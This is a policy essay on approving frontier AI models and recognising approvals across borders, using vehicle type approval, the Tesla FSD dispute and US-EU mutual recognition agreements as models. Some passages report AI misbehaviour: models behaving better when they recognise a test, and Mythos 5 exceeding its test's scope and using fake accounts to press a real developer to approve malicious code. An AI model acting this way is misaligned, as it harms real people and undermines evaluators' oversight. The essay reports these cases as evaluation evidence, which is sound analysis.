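Even measuring what a model can do has become harder as models improve. Before Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. Testers need tasks that a model fails despite a real effort, because a success shows only that its limit is higher. METR still judged that Mythos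 5 probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Anthropic's own tests had the same problem. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had "saturated", meaning that models now scored too high for the tests to tell them apart.

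A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. In its March review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought this might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's behaviour. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research and again accepted the conclusion, but found that the company's evidence did not establish it. METR relied partly on evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

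An authority deciding before release would not have had that evidence. It could get some by approving a model in stages, first for a few hundred users and then for everyone, much as drug trials move from small groups to larger ones. But a few hundred users might never try some of the things a million users would.

### What the regulator can see

The theory behind approval assumes that regulators see every test. Drug regulators come fairly close, because companies must register a drug before they try it on people, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians usually know about the trials. Even so, compliance after approval is poor. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study the drugs further.

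An AI developer can run thousands of tests on its own computers without any outsider knowing, and nobody keeps a register of them. The developer may also lack important information itself. According to the ai.rud.is post, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. The company had to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. An authority that had relied on the company's file would have made the same mistake.

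Outsiders now see much more than they did in 2024. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese news article that the company also provided hardware and office space and cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. This is closer to bank supervision than to a laboratory test, but on a tiny scale, as American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Unlike bank examiners, METR's staff also depend on the company's consent for their access.

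A regulator must also be able to find out that a product exists. Doctors, pharmacies and insurers make it difficult to sell an unapproved medicine widely, but a developer can build a model and use it internally without going through any similar intermediary. Anthropic's August report describes an unreleased system, called only "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The public knows about it because Anthropic chose to write about it. Carpenter and Ezell suggested that computing providers could report large training runs, and the EU's notification duty now requires developers to report them. They also pointed out that someone could steal and run a model that had failed its review, whereas a failed drug is harmless if it stays on the shelf.

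Their last condition is an industry with few firms and strong professions around them, which makes all of this manageable. Frontier AI has few firms, but the profession of testing their models is young. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

Carpenter and Ezell thought the greatest obstacles were enforcing the requirements and, perhaps above all, the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcing requirements on a handful of developers of closed models now looks easier, if legislators make the new access compulsory, but well-established indicators of catastrophic risk are still lacking.

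### Whether two laboratories would agree

Countries can accept each other's test results only if competent laboratories that test the same model get roughly the same answer. Chance alone can prevent this. In nine of the British institute's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in five on average, and the rules allow misbehaviour in at most one run in ten. If two laboratories each carry out ten independent runs, each has a 38 per cent chance of seeing no more than one bad run and passing the model, so there is a 47 per cent chance that only one passes it. If each carries out 100 runs and allows ten bad ones, the chance of disagreement falls to about 1 per cent. More runs do not help if the laboratories disagree because they use different methods.

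The best evidence on testing methods comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They assessed its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented things when asked to answer from a given text.

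The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards work in different languages. Institutes from nine members, led by Singapore, gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two models with downloadable weights. They used ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Both people and another language model graded the answers.

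The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Kenya's authority therefore could not have inferred from a pass in English how the model behaved in Kiswahili. The automated grader also agreed with the human reviewers less reliably in some cases than in others. The participants concluded that they needed culturally appropriate translations, better-tested instructions for the automated grader and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers. Until laboratories share such instructions, they could give the same answer different grades.

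A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants focused on how to run such tests because the methods were too new for the scores to mean much. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported in July that the network's members had completed their first guidance document on best practice, though they were still discussing how to evaluate agents.

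Laboratories that download a model's weights can check that they have identical files. When they test a closed model over the internet, they have to trust the developer to give them all the same version and settings.

Laboratories also need to use the same questions, but if they publish them, developers can train on the answers. To prevent this, the American standards institute, NIST, plans to grade models on data that only it holds, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Google DeepMind is also piloting a solution, using cryptographically secure environments, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. This could let a foreign authority test a model without revealing its questions to the developer or seeing the model's parameters.

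Two competent teams can still disagree about what the same behaviour means. In the British test, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but its unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training might have improved them, or they might have been more aware of being tested. The first explanation would support approving a newer model, but the second would be a reason to distrust its good results.

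The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This is safer, but it makes the tests less like real use and the results harder to compare with earlier results.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing so far to a trial of outside assessment. They began in October 2025, when METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the company's models as practice for possible future obligations.

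A year later, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Misalignment here means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during the company's checks.

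Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

An approval that rests mainly on a model's lack of some ability would not last long, because the argument has to be made again for a more capable successor. The review also matters for whether countries can recognize each other's approvals. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign authority with only the public version would have overestimated that monitoring.

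Fuller access gave METR more evidence but left some questions open. In November, after Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data, METR published a second assessment, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to read it.

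Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could publish its conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them. A government that wanted to rely on such an assessment would have to trust METR or get the same access.

### Pass marks or a safety case

An authority can approve a model because it reaches a fixed pass mark, or because the developer has made a convincing safety case and has sound procedures for keeping the model safe. China's 90 per cent rule for test questions is a pass mark. With a pass mark, a developer knows in advance what it has to achieve and can appeal if the authority miscounts. Another country can also compare the score with its own limit without employing many experts.

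A pass mark works less well for rare and serious harms. The Chinese rule allows 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, which may be acceptable for insults but not for instructions to make a biological weapon. Even a perfect score leaves room for many failures. Suppose a model's safeguards hold in 1,000 independent attempts to break them. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.003. The test therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 0.3 per cent. With a million similar attempts a day, the safeguards could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. Real attackers also change their methods when one fails, so the actual failure rate could be higher.

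In a safety case, the developer breaks its overall conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report takes this approach, with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Four further claims support the view that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists what could undermine the argument, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

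An assessor can challenge such an argument claim by claim, as METR did, and can consider safeguards that test scores don't reflect. The conclusion can also change gradually. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as very low in its pilot report and as low in August 2026, a change that a pass-or-fail result might have hidden.

However, the developer writes its own safety case and may choose its own standards. Between its last two reports, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, but an approval authority would have to decide on such thresholds itself. A safety case also goes out of date, so the authority needs to check the company's safety management system, the audited procedures it uses to find and control risks over a model's life. Regulators of automated driving have chosen to combine a safety case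 with audited procedures.

Test scores and safety cases can be used together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from several large Chinese technology companies, calls for capability thresholds set in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Such a threshold could determine which models need a safety case, without implying that models below it are safe. This seems the most reasonable use of test scores for frontier models at present. However, it makes it harder for one country to recognise another's approval, because a foreign authority can read a score quickly but needs experts, and probably confidential evidence, to judge a safety case.

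### Standards a certifier could use

International standards are more developed for companies' procedures than for models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An accredited certifier can audit a company against it, and another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers' competence. Certification shows that the company has a system for managing risks, but not that any particular model is safe.

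The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the technical standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, dealt with quality management, which again concerns company procedure. The standards the Commission requested for high-risk systems would not give a certifier a pass mark for a general-purpose model.

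Even a finished standard may not set numerical thresholds. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on what score would count as compliance for many of the properties the Act requires, including accuracy, robustness and freedom from bias. They expect much of the assessment to depend on expert judgement. A robustness result for a financial chatbot may mean little for a medical diagnostic tool, and they warn against fixing standards too early. They propose that assessors record how they decided what was good enough, so that later standards can build on those decisions. Until then, two notified bodies could apply the same article of the Act to the same system and reach different results.

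## How vehicle type approval works across borders

Under a 1958 United Nations treaty, a country must admit, without retesting, a headlamp that another country's authority has approved. United Nations records list 60 parties to the treaty. In June 2026 the forum that runs this system agreed on rules for self-driving cars, whose software is much harder to test than a headlamp.

### The 1958 Agreement, step by step

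The parties first agree on common rules, called UN Regulations, each covering a subject such as brakes or child seats. The European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015) sets out the procedure, as revised in a version of the treaty that took effect in 2017. Each draft needs four-fifths of the votes cast in a committee of all the parties. The UN Secretary-General then notifies the parties, who have six months to object, and any that don't respond are counted as consenting. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of the parties object, which means at least 13 if there are 60 parties.

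The EU can block a regulation alone, because it casts the votes of its 27 member states. A smaller party usually cannot, but any party can opt out by objecting to a regulation or announcing that it will not apply it yet. A party can also stop applying a regulation later, with a year's notice. Uzbekistan excluded 11 regulations when it joined in 2025, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. Countries can therefore choose the subjects on which they accept foreign approvals.

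Suppose a company wants to sell a headlamp in the Netherlands and Japan, which both apply the same UN headlamp regulation. If the Dutch authority approves the lamp, Japan must treat it as meeting Japanese law and cannot demand "any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Japan may keep a different national standard for makers who prefer it, but must accept the UN approval as an alternative.

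This duty normally covers only approvals under the latest version of a regulation. When the parties tighten a rule, they can allow a transition period, after which other parties may no longer have to accept approvals under the old version. An amendment binds every party that applies the regulation unless more than one-fifth of those parties object. A party whose objection fails has to accept the change or stop applying the regulation.

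### When one country disputes another's approval

If Japan finds that the lamps on sale are dimmer than the regulation requires, it tells the Dutch authority. That authority must get the fault corrected and keep all other parties informed. Meanwhile, any party may ban the sale and use of the lamp in its own territory, after considering how much the fault affects safety. If the lamps still don't meet the regulation after three months, the Dutch authority must suspend or withdraw the approval. It can extend the deadline by up to three months, but only if no other party applying the regulation objects. For faults in markings or paperwork, the deadline is six months.

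Japan, like any other party, can also request all the relevant information on which an authority based a decision to grant, refuse or withdraw an approval, and the authority must send it. If two parties disagree about the treaty itself, either can usually demand binding arbitration, but they can only negotiate disagreements about what a UN Regulation means.

The procedure has two weaknesses that would matter for AI. Only the issuing authority can withdraw an approval, which is a problem if that authority is reluctant to act, as some European authorities were when diesel cars cheated on emissions tests. The procedure also deals only with products that break the rules. If Japan concluded that the lamp met the regulation but that the regulation allowed too much glare, it would have to seek an amendment or give a year's notice. An AI model's dangerous behaviour may well be something no rule covers.

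### Countries where carmakers self-certify

American carmakers self-certify their cars, so the United States has no approvals for other countries to accept. The 1958 Agreement lets a country apply UN Regulations through self-certification, but it requires members to accept only each other's type approvals, not each other's self-certifications. A self-certifying member would therefore have to admit products that foreign authorities had approved, while other members would not have to accept its own makers' declarations.

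A second agreement, from 1998, avoids this problem by setting common rules without requiring countries to accept each other's approvals. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the parties, including the United States, write "global technical regulations" together. Each government then decides whether and how to adopt them into its own law, and can keep stricter rules. As a result, a carmaker may be able to sell one design in more countries, but it still has to satisfy each country's procedure.

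According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), decisions under the 1958 Agreement require a qualified majority, while those under the 1998 Agreement require consensus. A single government can therefore block a global technical regulation, even though the regulation would oblige it to do very little.

### A few authorities approve for many countries

Authorities exchange their approval documents through a secure database called DETA. It holds about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities and covers about 8,700 manufacturers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The treaty has 60 parties, so many probably rely mostly on approvals issued elsewhere. More than 23 authorities may issue approvals, however, because an authority can do so without uploading them. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles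 and components, though some may not be UN approvals.

Australia is a party to the 1958 Agreement but issues no approvals under it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records Australia's representative saying in January 2026 that the forum had given the country opportunities to influence the rules on automated driving. So a country can help write the rules and accept the resulting approvals without assessing any products itself.

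Authorities also use DETA to comment on each other's work before an approval. Under the guidance for the UN Regulation on cybersecurity, an authority uploads information at least 14 days before it grants an approval for the first time, and again whenever it changes its assessment methods. Other authorities have 14 days to comment. The approving authority must share the comments but still makes the decision. A cybersecurity assessment involves much more judgement than measuring a headlamp, so it makes sense for authorities to compare methods before they have to accept each other's conclusions.

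### The automated driving rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are switched on. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, and a parallel global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement. The work took about ten years. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters.

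An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The rules set no maximum number of crashes per million kilometres. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks.

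The safety management system must cover development, production and use. Internal and independent external auditors check it periodically. The authority therefore judges how the company works as well as what its car can do.

In the safety case, the manufacturer defines the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, including the types of road, speeds, weather and light, and then addresses the hazards that could arise there. A company whose system drives only on dry motorways does not have to show how it would handle a snowy village. The safety case is therefore much shorter than one for a general-purpose AI model would be.

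The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Because a simulation can be wrong in the same way as the system it tests, the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible. The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. Drafting papers from April and May, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), suggest that assessors could choose their own test situations, including some outside the conditions the system was designed for. If a car crashed during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the cause and, if the system had contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. At least some of the people who try out the system would have to be non-engineers.

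After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each car must also have a tamper-protected data recorder. Investigators can then compare the manufacturer's account of a crash with the recorded data, though they may need the manufacturer's help to interpret it.

The forum also had to amend about 90 existing regulations, some of which assumed that every car has a driver and controls for the driver.

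Two competent authorities could still read the same safety case and disagree. To reduce this risk, experts have been writing a guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes as a way to harmonise how authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules. But the guidance creates no new obligations and leaves a lot undecided. For example, the European Commission proposed removing references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size in tests of how a car responds when its system can no longer drive normally. The manufacturer would instead explain why it thought it had run enough tests, and one authority might accept that explanation while another might not.

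### What is in force and what is not

The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object, until the end of January 2027. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will then count as adopted and enter into force the same day, except for parties that have opted out. Until it enters into force, no authority can issue an approval under it that other countries must accept. UN News reported in June that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month, but that was wrong for this regulation.

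The estimate does not fit the twin regulation either. According to Sidley, a global technical regulation is established as soon as the committee under the 1998 Agreement adopts it, but it does not by itself change any country's law. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. American law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and rules that depend on a safety case do not meet that requirement well. China's representative said her country's regulation would build on the common draft but add more detailed provisions.

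### One car under many traffic laws

A headlamp works the same way in every country, but an automated car has to follow local traffic rules. An authority that approves such a car for use in twenty countries therefore has to judge whether the car will obey the rules of nineteen foreign countries.

A proposal on automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane, tries to deal with this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would have to provide a summary of its testing and its assessment of traffic rules for every territory where the system can be active. The approving authority would notify the authorities in those territories at least 30 days in advance. They could review the material and, if they disagreed, use the 1958 Agreement's dispute procedure.

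The international associations of carmakers (OICA) and parts suppliers (CLEPA) oppose mandatory advance notice. While the approval is under way, they would support sharing safety documents and lists of territories where the system complies. That would give the other authorities most of the information but no guaranteed time to act on it. The case for notice seems stronger, because the authority where the car will drive probably knows its own traffic law best, and 30 days is a small delay for a product that takes years to develop.

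Regulation No. 185 raises the same problem. In January Switzerland's representative asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive a foreign approval. The British representative replied that it applied only to those that grant one. By May the drafting group was seeking another three years for further work, which included reviewing the mutual recognition provisions, system updates and their thresholds, and the practical side of monitoring cars in service. Governments have agreed on how to assess a self-driving car, but they have not yet settled all the details of how they will recognise each other's assessments.

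### Tesla's driver assistance in the EU

A dispute over Tesla suggests how recognition might work for such systems. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and remain responsible. It is therefore a driver assistance system under Regulation No. 185, not an automated one.

Existing EU rules did not fit Tesla's system. The Finnish transport authority, Traficom (2026), explains that they allowed hands-free driving only on motorways. They were also written for cars with separate systems for separate functions, while Tesla's is a single end-to-end system.

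Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation lets manufacturers seek approval for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer has to show that its product is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which at first is valid only in that authority's country. Other member states can choose to recognise it. The European Commission can authorise an approval for the whole EU if at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the population, vote in favour. A vote against it would cancel the national approvals.

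RDW granted Tesla's FSD Supervised provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after examining the system for more than eighteen months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the evidence. The authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, compared them with data from recent Teslas without the system, and had its own experts check Tesla's statistics. For the time being, Tesla must report every month instead of once a year.

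After a parliamentary debate in June, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. This is more than thirteen times the distance covered by the European data before approval, but at 95 per cent confidence, a clean record over that distance rules out only rates above about one incident per 8 million kilometres. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that even among ordinary drivers, so this record provides little evidence about them. RDW also did not explain which incidents it considered relevant.

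Other countries took very different amounts of time to accept the same approval. *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium* (Shahan, 2026) reports that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium accepted it within about two months. Finland took seven months, even though only about 6,500 Finnish cars could use the system. Finland's Traficom reviewed the documents with Tesla and RDW and asked about situations that might not arise on Dutch roads. It asked how the system would overtake on winding two-way roads where hills block the view, and whether a driver could regain control on a slippery surface while the wheel was already turning. Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026) reported the Finnish approval on 11 November.

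The main dispute was about speeding. The driver could let the car go up to 50 per cent above the speed limit it had detected, or 120 kilometres an hour on a road with a limit of 80. Tesla argued that drivers needed some flexibility because the system sometimes misreads the limit, and because a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that the setting also made deliberate speeding possible. In June Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026).

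Germany's transport ministry preferred a compromise, and in October it backed EU-wide approval with a speed margin of 10 per cent (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). RDW approved that change in early November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*), so the car can now go no faster than 88 on the same road. Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers. France, which had at first said it would oppose the system, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. It has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads (Claims Journal, 2026, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*).

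The member states are due to vote on 15 December, eight months after the Dutch approval. They did not vote at two earlier meetings, and The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the Commission had postponed the latest meeting by two weeks. Nearly a dozen countries, most of them small, have followed the Dutch.

The states largely agreed on what the tests had found but disagreed about how much speeding to tolerate, much as the hypothetical countries X and Y agreed on a model's risk but not on whether to accept it. The threat of a no vote settled the disagreement, which more tests by RDW would hardly have done. The threat also changed the product for drivers in the Netherlands, where RDW had already accepted the wider margin.

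The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects to the procedure itself. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it complains that an unelected committee could allow hands-off driving across Europe behind closed doors, based on a single national approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it adds that the system appears to go beyond even the forthcoming UN rules on driver assistance. The complaint about secrecy has some merit, because RDW says it cannot publish commercially sensitive parts of the file. The vote also matters for other companies, because if the EU authorises the system, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use it.

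### What carries over to AI models

The procedures would be the easiest part to copy. Advance notice, access to another authority's file, the right to suspend a product locally and deadlines for correcting faults don't depend on the product being a car. Article 39 could also suit frontier AI, because one state can approve a product first, others can accept that approval when they are satisfied, and a later vote decides for all of them. Access to files would probably cause the most trouble, because a frontier model's file contains far more sensitive secrets than a headlamp's.

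Regulation No. 185 also suggests that countries can agree on how to assess safety. Even the American and Chinese governments supported an assessment that combines audits, a safety case, tests and monitoring, which is roughly what outside reviewers of frontier models have begun to do. But no authority has yet issued an approval under the regulation, so nobody knows whether countries will trust each other's judgment of a safety case. The United States and China also did not agree to accept other countries' approvals. If they took the same position on AI, the countries where most frontier developers are based would use the same assessment method as the rest of the world without agreeing to accept its approvals.

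The standard is harder to transfer to AI models. An automated car does one job in listed conditions, and people have some idea of what a competent and careful driver does, but a general-purpose model has no single human counterpart. An authority could perhaps compare a model's medical advice with a careful doctor's, but that comparison wouldn't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

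Monitoring also works better for cars than for AI models. Minor crashes are common enough that regulators can spot a dangerous system from monthly reports before it has hurt many people, whereas a biological attack carried out with a model's help would come without that early warning.

The vehicle system is also slow. Its members spent ten years writing the automated driving rules and then allowed six months for objections. The Tesla vote will come eight months after the first approval. A developer may replace an AI model in less time than that. An AI agreement would have to settle slow decisions, such as what a safety case must contain, in lasting rules, so that each approval covers only the evidence about a particular model.

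Finally, a country that refuses Tesla's system can keep it off its roads and avoid most of the danger. Refusing an AI model protects a country much less, because people abroad can still misuse it.

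## Mutual recognition in medical devices, telecoms and aviation

Members of the 1958 vehicle agreement wrote common rules before they accepted each other's approvals, but most mutual recognition agreements leave each side's rules as they are. In 1998 the United States and the EU signed an agreement of this kind for six product sectors, and other governments soon copied it. Two of its six annexes lasted, one worked for about six years, and three were never properly used. Regulators later rewrote the annex on drug factories, and it now works well.

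### The 1998 agreement, annex by annex

Under the framework text, *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a body in the exporting country checks a product against the importing country's rules. Each government proposes laboratories and certification bodies for a shared list, and the other can object if it has documented evidence. A joint committee handles disputes and must decide unanimously. If it cannot agree about a body already on the list, the government that objected can have that body suspended. A sceptical regulator therefore had many ways to resist recognition. The transition periods were meant to build enough trust between regulators that they would not use them.

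| Annex | What each side promised to accept | Transition period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Tests and certificates | 24 months | In use since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other) | Tests and certificates | 24 months | In use since December 2000 |
| Electrical safety | Tests and certificates | 24 months | Never in use |
| Recreational craft | Tests and certificates | 18 months | In use from June 2000 to 2006 |
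| Drug manufacturing | Factory inspection reports | 3 years | Never fully implemented; replaced in 2017 |
| Medical devices | Audits of makers' quality systems; reviews of some low- and medium-risk devices | 3 years, then 2 more | Defunct since 2003 |

Telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility were the easiest sectors. Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that telecoms relies heavily on international standards, and that companies ship parts and finished goods back and forth across borders, so delays are expensive. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 bodies for telecoms equipment and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. But the EU was moving to self-certification in both sectors. Once American exporters could declare conformity themselves, they no longer needed a certificate for Europe, so the annexes mainly helped companies exporting in the other direction. Hahn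 noted in a question to the European Commission that both annexes were still in place in December 2023 (*EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement on Conformity Assessment*, 2023).

The annex on recreational craft started quickly but attracted little interest. American boatbuilders already had good relationships with European certification bodies and kept using them. In 2012 the list contained no American body. The annex also covered only safety, so it no longer matched European law after the EU added limits on noise and emissions.

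The electrical safety annex failed because the two systems gave exporters very different access. American companies could declare that their appliances met European rules. European companies selling equipment for American workplaces needed certification from a laboratory that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had recognised. EU countries sent OSHA applications from their laboratories, many not in English, and OSHA rejected several because they were incomplete or because of the language. It also insisted on inspecting the laboratories itself, although the annex said it would rely on European authorities for that. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a working joint committee could have solved such problems. They also cite a study that found American electrical manufacturers opposed the annex because OSHA certification protected them from foreign competition.

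For medical devices, the two sides agreed to more than they were ready to carry out. European bodies were to audit manufacturers' quality systems for the FDA and evaluate some lower-risk devices under American rules, and American bodies were to do the same for the EU. The FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report written jointly with the Commission, records that after three years neither side was prepared to list any bodies, so they extended the transition by 24 months. In the following year, the FDA confirmed that two European bodies met its criteria and carried out six joint audits with European auditors. The annex was defunct by the end of 2003.

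The drug annex was narrower, covering factory inspections while each side still decided which medicines to approve. The FDA nevertheless thought it had to examine the laws, organisation and practices of every EU country, and complained that it had not been given enough money to do so. Canada showed that the work was feasible by evaluating the same 15 national systems in less time than the Americans had. But Canada wanted the result, while the FDA, according to one of its officials, refused to compromise its mission for "balance of trade purposes".

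In 2004 the Commission reviewed its agreements and decided not to negotiate any more of this type with the United States. Correia de Brito and colleagues quote its explanation that political agreements "cannot guarantee their implementation" when an independent agency is responsible. The Commission also found that confidence was hardest to build where technical requirements differed substantially. That year the two sides had much less difficulty concluding a separate agreement on marine equipment, such as life-saving gear. Both already followed International Maritime Organization rules, so each could accept the other's certificates for 49 types of equipment without further tests.

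### How drug inspections were rescued

By 2015 the FDA was carrying out more drug-factory inspections abroad than at home, according to *Drug Safety* (2024) by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Many European factories had good records, and visiting them used inspectors whom the FDA could have sent to riskier places. Abdoo (2019), writing for the FDA, gave this as a main reason for trying mutual recognition again. In 2012 Congress had also authorised the agency to recognise inspections by foreign regulators it considered capable. The FDA now had its own reasons to cooperate, whereas in the 1990s it had been reluctant and trade officials had pressed it to do so.

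The new annex followed nearly three years of joint work, according to FDA's *Mutual Recognition promises new framework for pharmaceutical inspections*. It took effect on 1 November 2017. The FDA assessed the national authorities one by one, starting with those it had already found capable. It recognised the last of the present 27 member states, Slovakia, in July 2019. Some recognitions are partial. For example, the agency does not rely on Malta's inspections of sterile drug factories, according to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*. Partial recognition let the agency start using good inspectorates without waiting for every authority to reach the same level in everything.

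The annex also reduced repeat testing. According to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), since July 2019 importers have not had to retest each batch of a human medicine in the EU if the maker produced and tested it in the United States. The two sides added veterinary medicines in 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the European veterinary authorities in May 2026. The agreement's operational scope still excludes human vaccines and plasma-derived medicines.

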